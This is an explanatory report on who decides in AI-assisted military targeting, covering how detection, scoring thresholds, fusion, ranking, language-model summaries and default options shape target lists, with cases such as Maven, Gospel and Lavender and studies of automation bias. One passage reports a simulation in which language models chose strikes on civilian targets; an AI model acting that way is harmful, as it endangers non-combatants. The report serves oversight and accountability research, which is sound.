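# Explainability and traceability of shared human and machine decisions in military targeting

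## The steps of a targeting decision and the actors in them

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose which people, objects and places to attack and decide what weapon or other means to use against each. Computers have assisted with parts of it for decades, for instance by detecting objects in the sky for air-defence crews. Newer programs rely on machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from example data. They sift imagery and intercepted communications, propose and rank targets, and draft the text that officers read before they approve an attack. Many states want such software to be explainable and traceable. Explainability means that a person can be given the reasons for a system's output in a form they can understand and use. Traceability means that records make it possible to reconstruct afterwards which data, software and people led to a decision.

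Explainability and traceability both matter when an investigator asks, after a strike, who decided that this was a target. The attack order normally names the person who approved the strike, but the paperwork may not show how the target came to that person's attention, or who or what had judged it to be military. Sometimes nobody can establish whether software was involved at all. According to Hehir's opinion piece *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), the US Department of War said this was the case when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024.

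### From a commander's aims to an attack

Each armed force has its own targeting doctrine. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses published American, NATO and Australian doctrine into a four-phase targeting cycle.

The targeting cycle begins when political leaders set limits on the operation and a commander decides what it should achieve and which kinds of target would serve that end. Software probably contributes little at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun call meaningful AI support for such choices "more of an aspiration than an actuality", though they add that wargaming programs may indirectly influence a commander's goals.

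Target development comes next and involves many more people. Intelligence analysts look for possible targets, identify each one and compile a file on it. Proposing a person, object or place as a target is called nomination. Weapons specialists choose a means of attack and estimate the damage it would cause nearby. A legal adviser, if one is available to the commander, checks the file against international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, to refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. Someone with the authority to do so then formally accepts the target, which is called approval. Software is already used in this phase. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports of programs that generate target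 lists by flagging people whose patterns of daily life correlate with those of existing suspects, and of language models that help to plan attacks.

During mission execution, the operator (for example, a pilot, drone crew or gunner) finds the approved target again, confirms it and attacks. A commander can often still call off the attack. Software can track the target's location or show which weapon is available. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage with the help of software, and their findings inform the next round of aims and target lists.

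In practice the phases repeat, run in both directions and sometimes happen at the same time. The attack happens during mission execution, but the decision to use force can originate there or in either earlier phase. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, divide the same work into the smaller steps of designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets, carried out by various actors at different levels of command. An investigator who interviews only the crew and the officer who signed the order will therefore miss most of the people involved.

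### People who acted before there was a target

Some of the people who shape a targeting decision never see the target or know which country the strike will take place in. A developer chooses the categories that an image-recognition program can report. If the list contains "command post" but nothing for a clinic with a radio mast, the program can only mislabel such a clinic or miss it. The people who label the training images decide what counts as an example of each category. Somebody also sets the threshold, the score a detection must reach before it appears on an analyst's screen. A lower threshold shows the analyst more real targets but also more false detections.

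Blanchard and Bruun count choices of this kind, such as fixing a general target type at the design stage, as targeting decisions. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records a 2023 panel of lawyers and engineers in The Hague that raised the same point. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, asked what level of accuracy is sufficient and whether a false positive is the same as collateral damage. She said designers will have to deal with such questions if nobody else answers them. A software engineer would then set a tolerable rate of error in attacks without military authority, and perhaps without noticing.

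In an older, rule-based program, a person wrote down each assumption, so an investigator can in principle find the line of code and its author. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that a machine learning system can generate such assumptions itself. For some of the rules behind a nomination, the investigator will therefore find only the people who chose the data and the training method, because no one chose the rule itself.

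### Supporting a decision and executing one

Most of the software in the targeting cycle consists of decision-support systems, which analyse, predict or recommend while a person formally takes the decision. Some only describe, by filtering reports or flagging a vehicle in a photograph. Others forecast enemy movements, nominate targets or propose a course of action. One system may do any or all of this. Gregor Pavlin, an industry scientist on the same panel in The Hague, thought the difference between these functions important because people further along have a chance to catch a program's errors when it only detects objects, but much less chance to do so when it selects actions.

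Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator carrying out those tasks. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Opinio Juris, 2026) observes that diplomats concentrated on these weapons until recently. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a June 2026 meeting in Geneva as the first UN gathering on military AI more broadly.

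For an investigator, the practical difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system is who chooses the particular target. People who deploy an autonomous weapon decide in general terms, for example that it may attack a certain type of vehicle within a certain area and period. The weapon then selects the particular vehicle. With a decision-support system, a person interprets the output and picks the target. Klonowska bases the distinction on physical connection. A decision-making system can link data processing to the use of force, while a support system requires a human to turn its output into action.

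The same equipment can fall on either side of that line. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's classification may have to depend on how it is used, including its configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements. An investigator would need to know which mode was on at the time, which cannot be determined from a technical manual alone.

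The ICRC holds that under IHL humans must make the legal determinations in an attack, and that responsibility for them rests with individuals and their commanders and cannot pass to a computer program. A person who approves an attack is therefore answerable for it, but decision support makes decision attribution harder. Decision attribution means saying which person or program made a given choice. A program that ranks targets changes which ones its user looks at, and it may also merge several steps that once had a person at each of them. Holland Michel argues, and the ICRC repeats, that this can leave the user only to approve or reject a finished plan, so that the one judgement left is whether to rely on the system.

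Klonowska goes further, arguing that it becomes impossible to separate the machine's influence from the human's. She made this argument in a panel discussion, without experimental evidence, and it is more convincing for some parts of the process than for others. Even commanders may be unable to reconstruct why they made a decision, but a log can show which program proposed which building and when.

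Nadibaidze and colleagues speak of "distributed agency" between humans and machines. They are wary of the word "support" because it presupposes that the software strengthens the person's part in the decision, when in many instances using the software appears to diminish that part. With autonomous weapons, by contrast, it may be clear that no person selected a particular vehicle. The hard question for an investigator is then what the commander could have foreseen when activating the weapon.

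### A building nominated as a command post

In a hypothetical case, a drone photographs a district of a town near the front. A vision model, a program that recognises objects in images, nominates one building as a command post because of antennas on the roof and vehicles in the yard. A second program combines this detection with intercepted radio signals and gives the building a score that places it high on the day's list. A language model writes a short summary of the file. An analyst reads the summary, opens some of the images, and passes the nomination on. A commander reads the summary and the analyst's note and approves the attack. A crew carries it out. Reports of dead civilians follow, and an investigator asks who decided that the building was a target.

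The verb "decided" covers at least three acts here. Somebody or something proposed this building out of all the buildings in the district. Somebody should have judged whether it really was a command post and whether attacking it would be lawful and worthwhile. And somebody authorised the attack.

Only the commander gave authorisation. The vision model originated the option of targeting the building, using categories that a developer had chosen and a threshold that someone else had set. The scoring program also contributed to originating the option, because a low score might have left the building so far down the list that no analyst opened its file.

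People will disagree about the merits of a targeting decision. A software score looks like a judgement, and the software is taking on more tasks. The Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* lists help with assessing proportionality among the things that such systems can now do. Neil Davison of the ICRC, also on the panel in The Hague, said that an algorithm's output is never equivalent to a legal judgement and is at most a technical proxy that supports one. Recognising the shape of a tank does not establish that attacking it is lawful at that moment. Whether it is lawful depends, among other things, on how people there are behaving and whether civilians are present.

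If Davison is right, only the analyst and the commander could have judged the merits of attacking the building, and quite possibly neither did. The analyst may have checked that the images matched the summary and left lawfulness to the commander. The commander may have taken the analyst's note as settling what the building was. In that case, each did a recognisable job, but the authorised attack went ahead without anyone having weighed the case as a whole.

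### What the commander saw

The commander in this case looked only at a screen showing a ranked list and a paragraph of text, never at the building. Such a screen is a cognitive interface, meaning a display or dialogue through which software filters, ranks, summarises or recommends and so shares in its user's reasoning. The term is not standardised. It is absent from the summary of states' views in the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), and states do not seem to use it in their formal positions. The established expression is "human-machine interface", which *Human-Machine Interfaces*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies to the hardware and software that ensure communication between machines and their operators. That includes both joysticks and ranked lists. The narrower term is useful for distinguishing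 interfaces that affect what the operator comes to intend, such as a ranked list, from those that carry the operator's intention to the machine, such as a joystick.

Another related term is "explainable interface". *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), a survey of research on people who work alongside autonomous systems, uses it for an interface that presents a system's processes and results in a form suited to the user's task. The survey treats this separately from the explainability of the underlying model. An interface can contribute to a user's reasoning without explaining anything, for example by showing a ranked list without reasons for the ranking.

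### Two questions to put to the system

Armies divided the three acts of deciding among different people long before they had software. Staff officers proposed targets and commanders approved them. An investigator can ask a staff officer why a building was on the list, but if a vision model identified the building, the investigator depends on the explanation features engineers built into the model and on the records somebody kept.

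The Secretary-General's report lists "explainability, understandability and traceability" together among the governance principles that states considered, but doesn't define the three terms. Researchers distinguish between such terms in different ways. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) contrasts explainability with transparency, yet its definitions of both depend on whether an operator can understand why a system decides as it does. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) includes the user's understanding of a result in traceability, along with monitoring, auditing and logging, and applies the principle to designers and developers as well as operators.

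Explainability means being able to say why a system produced a given output. For the vision model, a good explanation might be that the antennas and the vehicles raised the building's score and the shape of the roof made no difference. Traceability means being able to reconstruct who and what led to a decision. Here, the trace runs from the image through the model version, the threshold and the officer who set it, the summary, and the analyst to the commander.

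Explainability and traceability can exist without each other. An armed force might log every input and click around a model whose workings nobody understands. Or a system might show an analyst a clear explanation and then discard it, so that an investigator cannot find out what the analyst was told.

The two also serve people with different amounts of time. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher in military human-machine teaming who spoke on the panel in The Hague, warned that a user who cannot explain how a system reached its result may follow it blindly, but that too much information leaves the user no time to consider it. He wanted explanations to be brief. An investigator with months to spend will want detail that an analyst under pressure could not have used.

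The two questions do not fully cover the three acts of deciding. Nomination and approval are events, so a log can record both with times and names. An explanation of the vision model can add why the option arose. It is harder to establish whether anybody judged the option's merits, because explainability concerns the reasons for a system's output and not the analyst's reasons, which enter the record only if the analyst writes them down.

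## How software shapes a target before anyone approves it

When the commander in the hypothetical case saw the supposed command post, it was already ranked high on a list, with a paragraph of text beside it. Eight stages had produced that entry. People had made choices at every stage, and had made most of those choices before anyone photographed the district. Real systems merge some stages and repeat others, but they roughly follow the order below.

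| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | Available images, intercepts and old files | Training examples, and the live feeds to search |
| Detection | A drone image | A box around the building, labelled "command post" |
| Fusion | The detection, radio intercepts, earlier reports | One file on the building |
| Scoring | The file | A number, such as 0.83 |
| Threshold | Every scored building | The buildings above the cut-off, now nominations |
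| Ranking | The nominations | An ordered list |
| Written summary | The file | A paragraph |
| Default option | The list, the summary, the available weapons | A proposed action, ready to confirm |

### Choosing data and detecting objects

A vision model learns what a command post looks like from images that people have collected and labelled. If most of those images show desert bases in summer, the model will probably be less reliable over a snowy town. The commander cannot notice this, because the screen shows the detection and not the training images. People also choose which live feeds the software searches. The software cannot nominate a building that no drone has flown over, and it has hundreds of chances to make a mistake about a building under constant watch.

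Users may know very little about the data behind a result. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026) describe Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that claims to have compiled 2 billion images of faces from Russian social media and has offered its services to Ukraine. They consider the system's overall reliability unclear. A soldier who receives a match sees two similar faces but cannot see which groups the image collection covers poorly.

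In detection, the model compares parts of an image with each category its developer gave it and reports the closest match. The developer also decides how much of that comparison to display. The model might score a building 0.51 as a command post and 0.44 as a clinic, while the analyst sees only a box labelled "command post". No one later in the process can then tell a near tie from a clear match.

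### Combining sources and scoring the result

Fusion attaches reports from different sensors to one object. MetaConstellation, a platform from the American data company Palantir, takes in satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Some of its models find and track objects in images, while others identify people, places and intentions in text. Wood and colleagues base their description of the platform partly on Palantir's own claims, and they warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutinizing it.

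Someone has to write the rule that the software uses to match reports to objects. If the rule assigns a radio signal to any building within 50 metres of its estimated source, a signal from one house can be recorded in the file of the house next door. The approver reads "radio traffic" in that file but is never told about the 50-metre rule.

Scoring reduces the file to a number. Engineers may set the weights of antennas, vehicles and radio traffic by hand, or a program may derive them from past cases that people marked as confirmed. If staff marked buildings as confirmed because a commander had approved attacks on them, the program learns to predict approvals rather than military use, and it will reproduce earlier mistakes.

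A score of 0.83 can be read as an 83% chance that a building is military only if someone has checked that about 83 of every 100 buildings with that score were military. This check is hard to do in a war because nobody can walk through most of the buildings on either side of the front. The approver sees the score without knowing whether anyone has done the check.

### Where the threshold sits

The software nominates a building as a target when its score is above the threshold. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 buildings, 2,000 of them in military use, sensitivity is the share of the 2,000 military buildings that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of the other 98,000 that score below it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

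| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Military buildings nominated | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| Other buildings nominated | 4,900 | 980 |
| Total nominations | 6,700 | 2,380 |
| Share of nominations that are right | 27% | 59% |
| Military buildings missed | 200 | 600 |

With the lower threshold, almost three in four nominations are wrong, even though the software classifies 94.9% of the city's buildings correctly. Other buildings outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so the 5% of other buildings that are wrongly nominated far outnumber the 90% of military buildings that are correctly nominated. An approver who hears that the software is "95% accurate" could easily mistake that figure for the chance that the building on the screen is a real target.

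Raising the threshold removes 3,920 non-military buildings and 400 military ones from the list. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how carefully people will check the nominations and how much harm could result from missing the 400 military buildings. Approvers may not know that anyone raised the threshold, because each remaining entry looks the same as before.

The share of correct nominations also depends on how many buildings are in military use, even if the threshold stays the same. If an officer uses the software with the lower threshold in a quieter city, where only 200 of 100,000 buildings are in military use, it nominates 5,170 buildings, of which 180, or 3.5%, are correct.

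Fusion can greatly improve these figures if the sources are independent. Suppose radio intercepts also flag 90% of military buildings and 5% of the others, with errors independent of the vision model's. If the software nominates only buildings flagged by both sources, the list for the original city contains 1,620 military buildings and 245 others, so 87% of nominations are right. But if the supposed intercept is really an analyst's report based on the same drone image, the list still contains 6,700 buildings and is still 27% right, although every file appears to have two confirmations. To tell the difference, the approver would need to know where each report came from.

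### Ranking, summary and default option

A team of analysts that opens 300 files a day needs more than three weeks to get through 6,700 nominations, so the ranking largely determines which buildings anyone examines while the intelligence is fresh. Somebody chose the ranking criterion, which might be the score, the target's military value, how soon it may move, or how close an aircraft is. The commander sees that the building is fourth on the list, but not that it would have been ninetieth under another criterion, or what was in the files that nobody opened.

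The written summary removes more. Suppose an image analyst noted that the building was "possibly" a command post, that cloud hid half the yard and that the vehicles had left by the afternoon. A language model instructed to write two sentences may produce "command post with vehicles in yard". Every word has some basis in the file, but the summary omits the analyst's caveats. Staff officers also drop caveats, but they have read them first. The hidden choice here is in the model's instructions. Whoever wrote them could have required a statement of confidence and the best evidence against the nomination, or could have asked only for brevity.

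The default option is the one that takes the least effort to choose. A screen may show a proposed aircraft, weapon and time with "confirm" already highlighted, while a rejection requires a written reason. An interface designer chose that arrangement. The commander sees the proposed attack but may not see alternatives the software left out, such as watching the building for another day. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias, so a default can influence the decision more than its designer intended.

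### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The United States has published more about its targeting software than most countries. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with labelling drone footage, because its cameras recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the project, which also produces vision models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform where officers see those models' detections alongside many other kinds of data.

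CSIS's description covers most of the eight stages. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS takes this figure from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and industry sources told the think tank that the number has since grown significantly. Vision models find possible targets in live video, and each appears inside a yellow box. A user can select a box, compare the available means of attack, order a strike and watch its effects without leaving the program.

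An algorithm proposes and ranks the means of attack. The criteria CSIS names are time to strike, distance and fuel. The same interface shows where civilians are, but CSIS doesn't mention expected civilian harm as a criterion.

Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). This may well be true of selection and approval, but the statement doesn't cover the earlier stages, which determine the targets humans can select from.

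The platform has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a May 2024 contract provided for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces for a region or function. By March 2026 every combatant command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that by the end of September it become a program of record, with a permanent place in the budget.

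Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, according to a senior official quoted in Harper's (2026) *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Marine Corps extended access to all its echelons from 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Not all of these users choose targets. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a report on remarks by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the newer uses.

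Officials and contractors mostly describe the system's benefits in terms of speed:

- In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes.
- Stanley said Maven helped American forces to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, as Harper reports. That is about 340 a day.
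- Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

If the 50 planners worked 40-hour weeks, Sankar's figures imply that planning time per strike fell from four hours to about 14 seconds, which is too little for a planner to read even a short file. He was speaking only of planning, and other people may spend longer checking each target.

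None of these figures measures whether the targets were the right ones. CSIS states that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the performance figures in its explainer are about speed and staff numbers. It is also unclear which stages the software performed in each of the 13,000 strikes. That total might include both strikes in which Maven found the building and strikes in which an officer only used it to look up the nearest aircraft.

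The little public evidence on accuracy is less favorable. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain such as western Iraq, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hinder it. Airwars, which investigates civilian harm in war, doesn't say what test produced the figure or whether it counts missed objects, false detections or both. Without those details, nobody can use the figure in a calculation like the one for the city. The vision models may also have improved since.

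Airwars also cites Frank Whitworth, who then directed the agency that produced Maven's vision models, as saying that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". That would be one every 3.6 seconds across the whole system. The time each person had would depend on how many people shared the work, which the figure does not include. If software also helps to dismiss candidates, as Whitworth's description suggests, an approver who carefully checks every nomination will still never see the dismissed ones.

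### What language models add

Older parts of Maven recognise objects and display data. Language models were added later and run in the Maven Smart System through a Palantir layer called AIP, whose tools let officers ask questions about uploaded documents, use interactive assistants and build their own functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that such models can also take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An anonymous official credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both statements, but neither comes with a measurement.

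American officers have used these models in targeting. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of BBC reporting from October 2026, reports that satellite and drone data went from Maven to Anthropic's Claude and other language models. According to the BBC's sources, the models helped identify potential military targets and prepare one-page reports about them for senior officers.

When an analyst questions a language model in free text, the wording can change the answer. A conventional database search for buildings with antennas within a kilometre of the bridge returns the same list every time unless the data change. A language model builds its answer in pieces, choosing each as a likely continuation of all the text so far, including the question. "Is this a command post?" introduces a hypothesis that "What is this building used for?" does not, so the two questions can get different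 answers from the same file. Many systems also choose among likely continuations partly at random, so an analyst who repeats a question word for word may get a different reply. The commander who reads the final summary doesn't see the question or the answers the analyst discarded. The analyst can ask the model for its reasons, but the reply may not describe what produced the answer.

The choice of model matters too, and the Pentagon recently changed it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 5 October 2026 an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Several people familiar with the matter said the department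 was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran.

According to Clubic, Sankar told CBS that month that the Pentagon now relied on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and on open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a narrower statement by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". So in late 2026 the Maven Smart System apparently runs on other companies' models, though public statements don't establish which model does which task.

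*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports his statement that the change had no operational impact. That is plausible if he meant that work continued without interruption, but it would be more surprising if the new models gave the same answers. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three widely available models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, act as participants in 90 simulated international crises set in three regions. Over several turns, the models chose actions that included strikes on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian objects and gave the chosen actions a simulated casualty value to represent harm to non-combatants.

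All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a test of only one or two turns would have made the models look more restrained than they were.

These numbers don't predict how often Maven proposes an unlawful target. The models acted as decision-makers in a simulation rather than summarising files for an analyst, nobody had adapted them for military use, and newer models have since replaced all three. Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept and doesn't claim to measure the models against correct answers. The difference between models is the more useful finding. If it holds even partly for current models, replacing the model may change which targets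 the software proposes without changing how the interface looks.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza since October 2023 is the best-known case, but the evidence for it varies in quality. The Israeli military has acknowledged the system called the Gospel. In a November 2023 statement on its website, it described automatic tools that produce targets quickly and give an intelligence researcher a recommendation. The harsher descriptions come from people who worked with such systems. Airwars repeats one of these, Israeli officers' comparison to a "mass assassination factory".

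Most of what the public knows about the Lavender software comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an article that *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published in April 2024. By their account, the software gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage it had marked 37,000 people as potential targets. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. In a passage that Airwars quotes, he said he added nothing as a human and called himself a "stamp of approval."

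The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to *The Guardian* the same month. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom its forces may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

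The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender produced. If the database scored people for likely membership, as the officers said, it was making predictions. The accounts conflict less over the checks, because the military described what its directives require, while the officer described what he did. Both could be true if analysts neglected the directives under pressure. Six witnesses are more persuasive than one, but they may have worked in only a few units during a few weeks, and outsiders cannot test what they said. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that the precise role of such software in a particular use of force is difficult to identify without privileged access. Logs showing the scores, the threshold and the time each analyst spent on a file would be the decisive evidence.

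If Lavender worked as the officers described, the figure of 37,000 depended as much on where somebody set the score threshold as on conditions in Gaza. A slightly lower threshold would have added names without any new intelligence about anyone. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, so 26 officers could check the whole list in one eight-hour shift. In 20 seconds, an officer can confirm that a name matches a record but can hardly weigh the evidence that put the name on the list.

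## What the person at the screen adds to the decision

When a commander approves an attack, the system records a name and a time. The entry looks the same whether the commander studied the images for an hour or clicked "confirm" after reading one line, so it doesn't prove that anyone judged the target.

### Why people approve targets they have not judged

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two forms that automation bias can take. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong directions from the software, as when an analyst approves an attack on a clinic because the software labelled it a command post. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when an analyst assumes that a yard is empty of civilians because no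 civilian marker appeared on the screen.

Anchoring is the influence that the first figure or option a person sees has on their later judgement. An analyst who would have put the chance of a command post at 50% from the images alone might say 75% after seeing the software's score of 0.83. A proposed strike can have a similar effect, because the commander may compare it only with not striking.

Careful checking also takes time. In the hypothetical city, the lower threshold produced 6,700 nominations. At 20 seconds each, the pace one officer reported for Lavender, one person could check them in about 37 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 1,117 hours, or 28 working weeks. A commander who wants the list finished in a week must find 28 analysts, shorten the list or accept quick checks. The 20-second figure is disputed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026)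 cite a *Washington Post* investigation and think early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They point instead to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted.

It can be harder for an analyst to disagree with the software than to agree. A rejection may require a written reason, and it holds up an attack that other people have prepared. If the building later proves to be a command post, the analyst's name is on the rejection, whereas an analyst who wrongly approves a target can cite the software's score in their defence. Whole organisations can discourage dissent in this way. The CSET study cites the British Post Office case, in which 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted because officials trusted a faulty accounting system over the people it incriminated. But people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which ought to make rejection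 easier. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what a unit punishes.

### Measuring the reviewer's contribution

A simple measure of what a reviewer adds is the rate at which they approve correct nominations minus the rate at which they approve incorrect ones. Statisticians use the same measure to rate medical tests and call it Youden's index. The score is 1 for a reviewer who approves every correct nomination and no incorrect ones, 0 for one whose approvals are unrelated to whether the nomination is correct, and negative for one who approves incorrect nominations at a higher rate than correct ones.

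Of the 6,700 nominations, 1,800 are right and 4,900 are wrong. Three reviewers might handle them as follows.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right nominations approved | 1,620 (90%) | 1,620 (90%) | 540 (30%) |
| Wrong nominations approved | 4,410 (90%) | 980 (20%) | 1,470 (30%) |
| Score | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Total approved | 6,030 | 2,600 | 2,010 |
| Share of approvals that are right | 27% | 62% | 27% |

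All three reviewers are "in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who takes part in a system's decisions. Reviewer A leaves the list as inaccurate as it was, and an armed force could get the same result by deleting a tenth of the files at random. Reviewer C rejects 70% of the files but doesn't distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones, so a high rejection rate is poor evidence of scrutiny. Reviewer B makes the list more accurate but still approves 980 buildings that have no military use.

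To reach 0.7, reviewer B needs information that the software lacked or used badly, such as a second image, a report from someone who knows the street, or knowledge of what local clinics look like. Even a conscientious reviewer who sees only the label, the score and a two-sentence summary has little basis for telling a right nomination from a wrong one.

An armed force can't calculate the score from ordinary operations because it rarely learns the truth about the buildings it rejected, and its information about the ones it attacked may be biased. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) warn about assessments that count the people killed in a strike as combatants unless someone proves otherwise. A better method is to mix test files with known answers in with the real files, and remove the test files before they reach a commander.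 With 100 right and 100 wrong test files, reviewer B's measured score would fall between about 0.6 and 0.8 in 19 tests out of 20.

The score measures a reviewer's work over many files, so it can't show whether reviewer B judged one particular building. It also covers only identification, not whether an attack would be lawful.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers usually study automation bias by giving people a recognition task, letting them answer, and then offering advice that may be wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants viewed ten partly obscured pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right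 or wrong, were told it came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This includes rounds in which the advice matched that answer, so they must have switched more often when the advice contradicted it. The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Some of the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake.

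Participants also switched slightly more in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

This task is closer to air defence, where an operator may have only seconds to identify an aircraft, than to the selection of buildings, where an analyst can often ask for another image. But the participants were much less skilled than an air-defence operator. On average they got 53% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and many had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

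Holbrook and colleagues simulated drone strikes, first with 135 students and then with 423 online participants. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants didn't know that it disagreed with them in half the trials, whether or not they were right.

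When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases and the online participants in 67.3%. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in those trials, and the online group's from 65.0% to 41.3%. A humanlike appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their answer in 65.1% of cases when the robot was a plain machine that responded in a text box, and in 67.9% when it was an animated humanoid.

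The robot also affected participants' confidence. When it agreed with them and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information. Confidence fell by 8 or 9 points among those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed. If an analyst tells an investigator "I was certain", some of that certainty may have come from the software.

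Whether these participants trusted the robot too much depends on what they could have known. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than they were, and people who believe an adviser is better have good reason to defer to it. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence, and nobody told them during the task which answers had been right. An analyst who never learns which buildings were military is in much the same position. In other respects, the task was very different from targeting. It tested memory of a symbol rather than analysis of a building, and Holbrook and colleagues say it bears no resemblance to real military procedures.

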